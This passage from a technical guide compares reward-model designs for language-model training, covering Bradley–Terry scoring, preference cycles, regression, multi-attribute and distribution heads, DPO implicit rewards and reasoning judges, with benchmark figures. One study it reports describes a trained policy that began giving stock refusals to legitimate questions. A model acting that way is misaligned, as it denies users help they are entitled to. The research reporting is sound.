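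One epoch gives the team few training steps. After setting aside the test pairs and another 1,000 for choosing settings, it has at most 16,500 pairs to train on. Llama 2's batches of 512 pairs would give only about 32 updates, while batches of 64 would give about 258. Llama 2's smaller reward models used a learning rate that peaked at 0.00001 and fell to a tenth of that over the run. This is a reasonable starting point for full fine-tuning, but the best rate depends on the batch size, so the team should try several.

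### When preferences don't fit on one scale

Bradley–Terry makes a strong assumption about how preferences combine. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both score differences are about 1, so the model must predict that they choose A over C 88% of the time. It can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Such a cycle can arise even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three explanations of a tax rule, A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three explanations the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%.

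Individuals can be inconsistent too. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on this. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. A reader might choose answer A over answer B because A is more accurate, then choose answer C over A because C is shorter.

The same paper also reports that pairwise choices alone can't identify unknown groups of annotators with different tastes. Researchers need rankings of at least three responses to do that.

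It isn't clear how often preference cycles occur among chatbot responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* illustrates them with fruit and rock-paper-scissors, which shows only that they are possible. Most preference datasets can't be used to measure how often they occur, because they contain only one comparison per prompt. A ranking from one person doesn't help either, because it can't contain a cycle.

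The team could measure this by taking 200 prompts with three responses each and collecting a separate judgement on each of the three pairs, which would cost about $480 at the earlier rates. If there is a true order and each judgement is wrong 16% of the time, about 13% of the triples will look cyclic by accident, while random answers would give 25%. Only a rate clearly above 13% would suggest a cause other than ordinary error.

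A **general preference model** drops the scores and predicts P(A beats B) from the prompt and both responses. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that such a model usually relies on a language model's next-token predictions and trains with the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected). Its predictions don't have to form a consistent order. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) trained a score-based model and a general one from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma checkpoint and the same data, and suggests that the general model may generalise better.

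Without scores, policy training needs a new goal. These methods treat training as a game between two policies, in which the winner is the one whose response the preference model favours. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For the three tax explanations, the equilibrium policy gives each one a third of the time.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reduces this by having the network process each response only once. It gives each response a short vector instead of a single number, then combines two vectors with a formula whose result changes sign when they are swapped. Two numbers per response are enough to represent a cycle. For example, if three responses are points spaced evenly around a circle, and the score for one over another is the sine of the angle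 between them, each response beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the consistent and cyclic parts of preference separately.

Sun and colleagues defend scalar rewards on practical grounds. They argue that a reward model is used to identify better responses, so its probabilities can be wrong as long as it ranks the responses correctly. By this argument, the Bradley–Terry formula isn't essential either, and they also propose training an ordinary classifier.

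The argument works well for picking the best of several responses, which is how they tested their models, because doubling all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which response wins. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores matters. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.5, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by about 5, and doubling the gap to 1.6 multiplies that ratio by about 25.

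The argument also doesn't answer the objection about cycles, because it assumes that a true order exists. If the team's test shows few cycles beyond those expected from error, a scalar reward should lose little. If it shows many, the team should check whether they come from groups of users with different tastes, since separate reward models for those groups may be simpler than a general preference model.

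## Classification, regression and distribution heads

The scalar head is often called a "sequence classification" head, which is misleading. When developers set the Transformers library's class of that name to one label, it returns an unbounded score instead of a category.

With two labels, the class returns two numbers, z_good and z_bad, which softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "good" is σ(z_good − z_bad), which depends only on the difference between the two outputs, and a single output could supply that difference. The labels and loss used to train a head therefore determine whether it is a classifier.

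| Head | Output | Loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad classifier | Probability that one response is good | Cross-entropy for each response | Good/bad labels, or pairs split in two |
| Pair-reading classifier | Probability that A beats B | Cross-entropy for each pair | Comparisons |
| Regression | A predicted rating | Squared error | Ratings |
| Multi-attribute | A rating for each attribute, combined by weights | Squared error, then often Bradley–Terry for the weights | Ratings for each attribute, and comparisons if the weights are learned |
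| Quantile | Several points of a range of ratings | Quantile loss | Ratings |
| Diffusion | Random samples of possible ratings | Error in predicting added noise | Ratings, or comparisons with an extra loss |

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label.

### Judging one response as good or bad

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users suit a good/bad classifier directly. A team with comparisons can also split each pair, labelling the chosen response "good" and the rejected one "bad". The loss for the two responses is then

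−log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r).

For a preferred response scored 1.2 and a rejected one scored 0.4, the classifier's loss, summed over both responses, is 1.18, and the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.37. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but raises the classifier's loss to 10.4, so the classifier's scores have a fixed zero point. When the training labels come from splitting comparison pairs into separate responses, a score of zero corresponds to a response that wins half its comparisons, which may still be bad.

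A rejected response may be excellent and have lost to an even better one. Sun and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the classifier learns how often a response wins, rather than whether it beats a particular opponent. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the responses win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons. The corresponding classifier scores are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which are in the right order but have wider gaps than the true scores.

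This works because all three responses are compared against similar alternatives. If the team later compares responses from its improved policy only with one another, half of them will still get the label "bad". The classifier would then be trained to score them no higher, on average, than the early model's responses.

Sun and colleagues assume in their formal argument that annotators pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the true gap in quality is larger. Under that assumption, a model that nearly always agrees with the annotators must order most pairs correctly. A classifier that labels both responses in a pair correctly also orders them correctly, so the share of pairs it misorders is at most the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected responses.

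The guarantee requires almost perfect labels. For it to cover about 80% of pairs, the model could have to match 99.75% of the annotators' choices, with annotators right at least 98.7% of the time on nearly every pair. Human annotators who agree with one another 73% of the time are far less accurate than this. The bound on misordered pairs is also loose. With error rates of 30% on each side, it would allow up to 60% of pairs to be in the wrong order, though the real figure would usually be much lower.

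The practical case therefore depends on the experiments, which included more than 12,000 runs. Sun and colleagues generated responses with six language models, labelled pairs with an existing reward model, and added errors, more often on close pairs. They then trained small networks and sets of decision trees on fixed vector representations of the responses. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses.

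The classifiers generally beat Bradley–Terry with 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. If the team's annotators err on about 16% of pairs, its data is in the range where classifiers did better. However, the experiments used no human labels and trained no backbones, so the advantage may not hold when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. The team can test this by changing only the loss, because the classifier can use the same network and pairs.

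### Reading both responses at once

A pair-reading classifier, like a general preference model, takes both responses as input together. This should help with pairs whose hidden states would be almost identical if the responses were processed separately. Developers usually train it on each pair in both orders so that it doesn't learn to favour a response because of its position.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists two reward models built on Llama 3 8B. The model that reads both responses together scored 85.7 on RewardBench, while the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each response separately, got 83.6. Most of the difference was in reasoning, where they scored 94.7 and 86.4. These were existing models, so they may differ in more than how they read responses.

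Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found the opposite when they trained both kinds on HelpSteer2-Preference. A 70-billion-parameter model that read both responses and chose the better one scored 90.0, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. They suspect choosing between responses is harder because the model has to assess both and then compare them. Their training set had only 6,766 pairs, so more data might change the result.

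A clearer disadvantage of a pair-reading classifier is the compute it needs. To rank 16 responses of 400 tokens each to a 200-token prompt, a scalar head reads each response once with the prompt, for a total of 9,600 tokens. A pair-reading classifier has to judge 120 pairs, which takes 240 readings if it reads each pair in both orders. At 1,000 tokens per reading, that is 240,000 tokens, 25 times as many. Doubling the number of responses to 32 doubles the scalar head's total and roughly quadruples the classifier's.

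A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons to find a winner among 16 responses. But one wrong judgement can eliminate the best response, and the tournament doesn't produce the score for each response that policy training usually needs. Pair readers are therefore better suited to a few close decisions than to scoring thousands of responses.

### Predicting a rating

A regression head has the same form as a scalar head, but its loss is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the model's prediction and *y* is a human rating. If the model predicts 2.2 for a response rated 3, the loss is 0.64.

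The main advantage of predicting ratings is that the scores have a defined meaning. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. A developer filtering examples for supervised fine-tuning could keep only those with a predicted rating above 3, even if each prompt has only one response. By contrast, the best Bradley–Terry model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which have no defined meaning.

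The comparison of regression with Bradley–Terry is unusually well matched because the same annotators rated and compared the same responses, and every model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. "Weighted" means that each pair's loss was multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
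| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then ordinary Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the two methods work about equally well if the loss uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength. Their results on RewardBench support this, since the best versions of each method differ by 0.3 points and sampling error alone is about half a point with the benchmark's 2,985 pairs.

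The case for combining them is weaker. The combined model was trained on both ratings and comparisons, while the others had only one kind of label, so its advantage could come from the extra labels rather than the two-stage method. A fairer test would have given the single-method models extra labels of their own kind. The results also cover only one backbone and one benchmark. The researchers' best reported result, 94.1, came from a further step in which they moved the weights about one and a half times as far from the regression model as training had.

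### One output per attribute

A single rating can't show whether a response scored well because it was accurate or because it was long. ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

One reward model uses the frozen backbone of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B. A linear layer with 4,096 weights per attribute predicts a rating for each attribute from the last token's hidden state. Because the backbone doesn't change, the researchers could save all the hidden states once and fit the layer on a CPU. The training ratings came from eight datasets.

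A second small network, the gating network, takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the ratings. For example, if a response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.76. On a dangerous prompt, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, and the same scores would give 0.27. The researchers trained the gating network on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept everything else frozen.

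Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, chosen so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM averaged 90.8 across RewardBench's four main categories, while the model that supplied its backbone averaged 84.7. But ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, so the gain can't all be attributed to the new head. The advantage doesn't appear on five newer benchmarks, where *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.3 for the original scalar head on the same backbone.

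Separate ratings can also be mixed to create different sets of preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) does this with pairs of ArmoRM's attributes, then tests the trained policies on five attributes, three of which it did not use in training.

A developer who switches from an ordinary scalar model to ArmoRM also has to account for a much smaller score scale. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of how scores form inside reward models, reports typical gaps between two responses of 4 to 10 points for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. In policy training with a penalty strength of 0.5, a gap of 4 multiplies the better response's relative probability by about 3,000, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.2. The penalty strength therefore needs retuning for each reward model.

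**Training the outputs together.** In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in a reward model for questions about images. GPT-4o rated each response on both qualities and assigned each quality a weight for that question. All three reward models used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone.

- The single design predicts only the combined score.
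- The sequential design first learns the two ratings, then freezes that part and trains a small network to turn them into a combined score.
- The parallel design learns both ratings and the combined score at the same time, each with its own output on the shared backbone.

On pairs whose combined scores differed by at least 2, accuracy was 79.1% for the single design, 85.5% for the sequential one and 96.3% for the parallel one. Policies trained with these reward models ranked in the same order on BeaverTails-V, a safety benchmark, with helpfulness win rates of 14%, 51% and 63% against the starting model. The policy trained with the single design began giving stock refusals, even to legitimate questions.

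The comparison favors the parallel design because the single model never received the separate ratings, so it had less information to learn from. Wen and colleagues' proof that the parallel design has lower error relies on the same advantage, since it adds the information from the extra labels to the information from the combined score.

The sequential model is limited because its final network receives the two ratings but not the question, and the right balance between them depends on the question. An answer rated helpful but risky gets the same combined score whether the user asked about homework or explosives. A gating network like ArmoRM's would fix this, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and later judged the policies. The results support training on attribute ratings when they exist, but give little evidence of how much of the gain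 comes from training the outputs together.

### Returning a range of ratings

If half the annotators give a response 0 and the other half give it 4, a regression head's best prediction is 2, which nobody chose. A distribution head can represent both groups. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) does this by predicting several quantiles for each attribute. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that a rating falls below 10% of the time.

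For a quantile τ with prediction *q* and actual rating *y*, the loss is

τ × (*y* − *q*) when *y* is at least *q*, and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) when it is lower.

With τ = 0.9, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is one point too high adds 0.1. The loss is therefore lowest when about 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. Dorka trained these linear outputs on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone and combined the attributes with a gating network, as in ArmoRM. The model averaged 91.2 on RewardBench, only 0.4 points above ArmoRM.

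Dorka takes a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles, so the combined range doesn't reflect conflict between attributes, although it can still reflect disagreement about each one. For example, if one attribute is always 0, another is always 4 and their weights are equal, every combined quantile is 2.

Predicting a range of rewards lets developers penalise responses that some people would hate. Dorka replaces the average reward with the average of −e^(−λ*r*), where a larger λ gives more weight to low ratings. With λ = 1, a response that everyone rates 2 scores −0.14, while one with equal numbers of 0s and 4s scores −0.51, even though both average 2. Policies trained with this score produced fewer extremely bad responses.

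**Diffusion heads.** The diffusion head in *Diffusion Reward Models* generates random samples of the rating, rather than predicting a fixed set of points as quantile heads do. It uses a method better known from image generators. Training adds random noise to a set of human ratings and teaches a small network to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and the response's hidden state. To score a response, the head starts from pure noise and removes it in 10 steps. Repeating this from 32 random starts gives 32 possible sets of ratings, which Wang, He and colleagues usually average into one reward.

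For comparisons, which have no ratings, the method gives the chosen response an artificial target one point above the rejected one's and adds a Bradley–Terry loss. The backbone stays frozen in both versions, and the head has about 12 million parameters.

Wang, He and colleagues say their main comparison uses the same data and backbone throughout, so only the head differs. The table gives the average of six scores from five benchmarks, then the average without RMB, the benchmark with the largest gain.

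| Head | Backbone | All six scores | Without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Llama 3 8B reward model | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Quantile | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| ArmoRM | Same as the diffusion head | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Original scalar head | Same as the diffusion head | 64.3 | 63.1 |

The quantile model and the diffusion model have different backbones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the head. ArmoRM shares the diffusion model's backbone and rating data, but it weights its attributes with a gating network, while the diffusion model averages all 19 equally. ArmoRM's linear layer is also far smaller than the diffusion head. A better control would be an ordinary network with 12 million parameters, trained to predict the same ratings with squared error. The researchers also tuned the diffusion head on RewardBench 2, one of the five benchmarks.

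The RMB scores may not be comparable either. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests both choosing between two responses and picking the best of several. The diffusion models score about 14 points higher in the main results than on the best-of-several part, while most of the other models score about 8 points higher. This pattern would arise if the diffusion models' main results covered only the easier pairwise part and the other models' results averaged both parts. Averaging both parts for the diffusion model would lower its overall score to about 65.0, only 0.7 points above the original scalar head.

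The samples carry some information about annotator disagreement. On HelpSteer2 responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 38% of the diffusion model's outputs had separate clusters. The share rose to 63% on responses that received both high and low ratings. On RMB, excluding the 30% of decisions the model was least certain about raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points. A team could send the excluded cases to people.

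The range was much less useful when the model had to make every decision. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average reward improved the choice of best response by less than 0.4 points. Policy training with the diffusion model raised the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 59.4 to 74.8, compared with 73.6 for the original scalar head. That experiment used only the average reward, so it didn't test whether the range helps. The diffusion model took 64 milliseconds to score one response, compared with 39 for the scalar head.

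### Choosing a head

The team's 17,500 single judgements suit a scalar head with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team could use the 500 pairs with five judgements each to test whether a distribution head detects disagreement, but there are too few of them to train one well. If the team collects helpfulness ratings alongside comparisons in its next round of annotation, it could try regression followed by Bradley–Terry.

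| Labels available | Use of the score | Head that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Training a policy or ranking many responses | Scalar head with the Bradley–Terry loss |
| Comparisons with many wrong labels | Picking the best of several responses | Scalar head, tested against a good/bad classifier |
| Comparisons | Deciding between a few close responses | Pair-reading classifier |
| Thumbs up or down on separate responses | Filtering or ranking responses | Good/bad classifier |
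| Ratings on one scale | Keeping responses above a fixed standard | Regression head |
| Ratings and comparisons of the same responses | Training a policy | Regression first, then Bradley–Terry |
| Ratings on several attributes | Changing priorities by prompt, or finding out why a response scored well | Multi-attribute head with a gating network |
| Ratings, with several per response for at least a test set | Sending disputed cases to people, or avoiding responses that some users would hate | Quantile or diffusion head |

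## Using the language model's own output as the reward

All the heads described so far replace the language model's output layer. Developers can also keep that layer and take the reward from the probability of one token, a written verdict, or the probability of the whole response.

### The probability of "Yes"

The simplest design puts the prompt *x* and response *y* into a question such as "Is this a good response?" and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes":

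*r*(*x*, *y*) = P("Yes" | question, *x*, *y*).

Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, with the correct label as the target. Like a scalar head, this design needs only one pass through the network. The two are also mathematically similar. The output layer has a vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so if nearly all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No",

P("Yes") ≈ σ((*w*_Yes − *w*_No)·*h*).

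This is a scalar head followed by σ, but its weights start from pretrained values that already relate to the question, whereas a new scalar head starts from random weights.

For comparisons, the question contains both responses, and the next token is "A" or "B". Policy training therefore needs a second response to compare with each sampled one. A common choice, described in *RRC*, is the response the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The reward is the probability that the sampled response beats that one.

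### Written judgements

A reasoning judge writes an analysis before it gives a score or verdict. A chat model can do this with prompting alone, but training usually makes it more accurate. If annotators gave reasons for their choices, developers can fine-tune the judge on those reasons.

Another method is to train the model by reinforcement learning, using the human label as the correct answer. Wu and colleagues give a judgement a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the format is wrong. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. If six of eight judgements are right and the other two get 0, the average reward is 0.75, so training makes the six more probable and the other two less probable. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average,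 so the model learns nothing from that pair.

This reward doesn't measure the quality of the argument, so training can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. When the label is wrong, training reinforces arguments for the worse response. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) adds a reward for sound reasoning, scored by another language model. It also warns against rewarding the reasoning alone, because the judge may then give verdicts that contradict its analysis.

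### Rewards implied by a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β, in which e^(*r*/β) multiplies each response's original probability, and solves it for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)),

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Here π is the trained policy and π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy before training. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the chosen response's log probability by 3 and lowered the rejected one's by 5. The rewards are 0.3 and −0.5, so the difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37.

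Any policy trained this way can therefore score responses, but these implicit rewards are often less accurate than a scalar head's. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
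|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how the implicit reward treats individual tokens. If the backbone is frozen, a training step on one pair changes a scalar head's score for another response in proportion to *h*·(h_c − h_r), where *h* is that response's hidden state. "Certainly" and "sure" have similar hidden states, so raising the score of one also raises the other's. With an implicit reward, the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position sum to one, so making "sure" more probable can make "certainly" less probable.

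They tested this by training models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using a few fixed phrasings. Scalar heads and implicit rewards both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar heads were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against an older explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. The implicit models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scalar heads, but never produced a valid route.

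Implicit rewards sometimes do better, as when they led by 10 points on maths and code after chat training, though the cause is unknown. Models that use the probability of "Yes" as the reward also keep the original output layer, and they behaved like scalar heads in these tests, so keeping that layer isn't the problem in itself.

### Scalar models against reasoning judges

Supporters of reasoning judges argue that a scalar model has to reduce every quality of a response to one number without reasoning first. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scalar models rely on features that tend to accompany better responses, such as detail or a polite tone, even when those features are irrelevant to the prompt. A reasoning judge can solve a maths problem itself, reason for longer about hard cases and write an explanation that developers can read.

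Liu and colleagues argue that the main weakness of earlier scalar models was their data. Their Skywork-Reward-V2 uses an ordinary scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle errors despite differences in style. The best reasoning judge they compared it with has 32 billion parameters and scored 83.9.

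The results were more mixed on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. The three language models in this table acted as judges without special training for the task.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
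| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

The scalar model scored highest on knowledge and, by a small margin, on maths, but it scored well below the two reasoning models on logic and code. Those two models date from early 2025, and current reasoning models are much stronger, so the gap on logic and code has probably grown.

These comparisons mix the effect of the design with the effects of different data and backbones. Lee, Bai and colleagues (*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, 2026) trained both designs from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 prompts. Rank correlation here is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, measured on data like the training set. PPE Correctness is another benchmark with checkable answers.

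| Model | Rank correlation | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Judge, prompted only | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Judge, trained with reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |

The scalar head was better on familiar data, but the trained judge was better on RM-Bench. Most of the judge's advantage came from maths, where it scored 90.9 and the scalar head scored 71.1. It led by 3.1 points on chat and 1.4 on code, and was slightly behind on safety. On the part of PPE Correctness that tests instruction following, the scalar head scored 64.1 and the trained judge 52.3. The judge was given all the responses to a prompt together, while the scalar head scored them separately, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

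Other evidence also suggests that maths is the judges' main strength. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a generative and a scalar reward model, built on the same base model, each picked the best of 16 answers to school maths problems. The generative model's picks were right 93.4% of the time and the scalar model's 91.0%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests long responses, found that most scalar models scored only about 70% on mathematical reasoning. Generative models did better on those problems, but judges fine-tuned for evaluation did poorly on other tasks, partly because they lacked relevant training data.

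*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a scalar model needs one pass per response because it doesn't generate text one token at a time. Wu and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model and found that a one-token verdict took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds, about 230 times as long. At these speeds, judging InstructGPT's 256,000 policy-training responses one at a time would take about 8 hours with one-token verdicts and 80 days with reasoning. Processing them in batches on several GPUs would shorten both times, but reasoning would still require far more computation.

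### Reasoning only about uncertain cases

Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow Thinking RM tries to save time by reasoning only when a quick answer looks doubtful. The model reads both responses and gives a probability to "A" and "B" as its first token. The first stage of training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these probabilities:

−log σ(P(correct) − P(wrong)) − log(P(A) + P(B)).

The second term penalises probability on any other token. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the first term stays between 0.31 and 1.31, which limits the influence of a wrong label. In the second stage, the researchers add the word "tie" to the prompt to trigger written reasoning, and train that reasoning with GRPO. Skipping the first stage lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's JudgeBench score from 69.4 to 55.1, because the model often failed to reach a verdict.

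After training, the model starts reasoning only if P(A) and P(B) are close and other tokens receive too much probability. The thresholds are the average values for pairs that the model ranked correctly during training.

| Mode, 8-billion-parameter model | Average on three benchmarks | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 77.6 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning only when uncertain | 84.3 | 19.1 |
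| Always reasoning | 84.2 | 26.1 |

The model still used reasoning in 61% of cases, so the saving was modest. The switching rule worked well, since only 3.8% of the quick verdicts it accepted were wrong. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the quick verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 18.1%.

The hybrid's small lead over the Skywork scalar model with the same backbone came entirely from RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues leave Skywork's Llama version out of their main comparison, though it averages 89.7 on the same three benchmarks without any reasoning.

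*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) instead samples five short outputs in parallel and reasons at length only if they disagree too much.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Fast-Slow Thinking RM only compares pairs of responses, but policy training needs a score for each response. The probability of the verdict token is a poor score when the verdict follows written reasoning. Once the reasoning includes a winner, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so a narrow win gets the same reward as a clear one.

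*RRC* instead rewards a response for the comparisons it wins. In the self-competitive version, the reward is proportional to the number of other responses to the same prompt that the response beats. The anchor-guided version counts wins against a fixed set of responses from a reference policy. The judge can also vote several times on each comparison, and the self-competitive version resolves cycles in the preferences by favouring those with the most votes.

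The researchers trained scalar and generative reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on the same comparisons, then used each to train a policy of the same size. The table gives the policies' scores on two chat benchmarks and a maths test.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar head | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Token probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
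| Token probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins against other samples, 8 votes | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Using token probabilities as the reward was hardly better than using the scalar head, while counting wins improved results on all three tests. The anchor version scored 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2 with a single vote, so voting wasn't essential. But some of the gain from counting wins may come from making more comparisons, because the token-probability method compared each response with only one other. Averaging token probabilities over the same anchors would test this. Unlike the scalar model, the generative model was also trained on annotators' written reasons.

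The method takes a lot of computation. With 16 responses, 8 anchors and 8 votes, each prompt needs 1,024 written judgements, compared with 16 passes for a scalar head. Anchors don't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons. With one vote per comparison, judging the 16 responses against the 8 anchors takes 128 judgements, while comparing every pair of responses takes 120. If the policy improves enough to beat all the anchors, every response gets the same reward, and developers would need to replace the anchors with better ones.

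### A scalar head that reads the reasoning

In LatentRM, introduced by Lee and colleagues, a language model reads all the responses to a prompt, writes criteria, evaluates each response and gives it a score out of 10. A second copy of the model, with a scalar head, reads the whole written analysis and converts the hidden state just before each score into that response's reward.

The two copies train together. For each prompt, the first copy writes eight analyses, and the scalar copy learns from them with the Plackett–Luce loss. The first copy's reward for an analysis is the log probability that the scalar copy then gives to the correct ranking, minus the average over the eight. This reward favours analyses that help the scalar head predict the correct ranking, even if their written scores are wrong.

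LatentRM reached a rank correlation of 0.712 on familiar data, 82.8 on RM-Bench and 72.1 on PPE Correctness, beating both the scalar head and the trained judge on all three. A simpler combination, which rewarded the analysis for the accuracy of its written scores, came close at 0.706, 81.7 and 71.9. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving the scalar head reasoning as input. The evidence for the joint objective is weak because Lee and colleagues ran each method only once. LatentRM was worse than the plain scalar head at instruction following (55.4 against 64.1).

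They also trained policies with each reward model and had a language model compare the results. LatentRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's policy, 51.5% against the judge's and 52.0% against the simpler combination's. With about 1,000 prompts, the last two are too close to 50% to establish a difference. LatentRM also needs two networks, and each analysis can be up to 8,192 tokens long.

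If a judge model's reasoning is useful but too slow, developers can train a smaller model to reproduce the judge's scores without reasoning. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for generated images. A 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about an image, then gives a probability to each possible score. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to predict those probabilities directly. The teacher agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. This method may work less well for maths or code, where the right verdict can depend on steps that are hard to do in a single pass.

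### Choosing for the team

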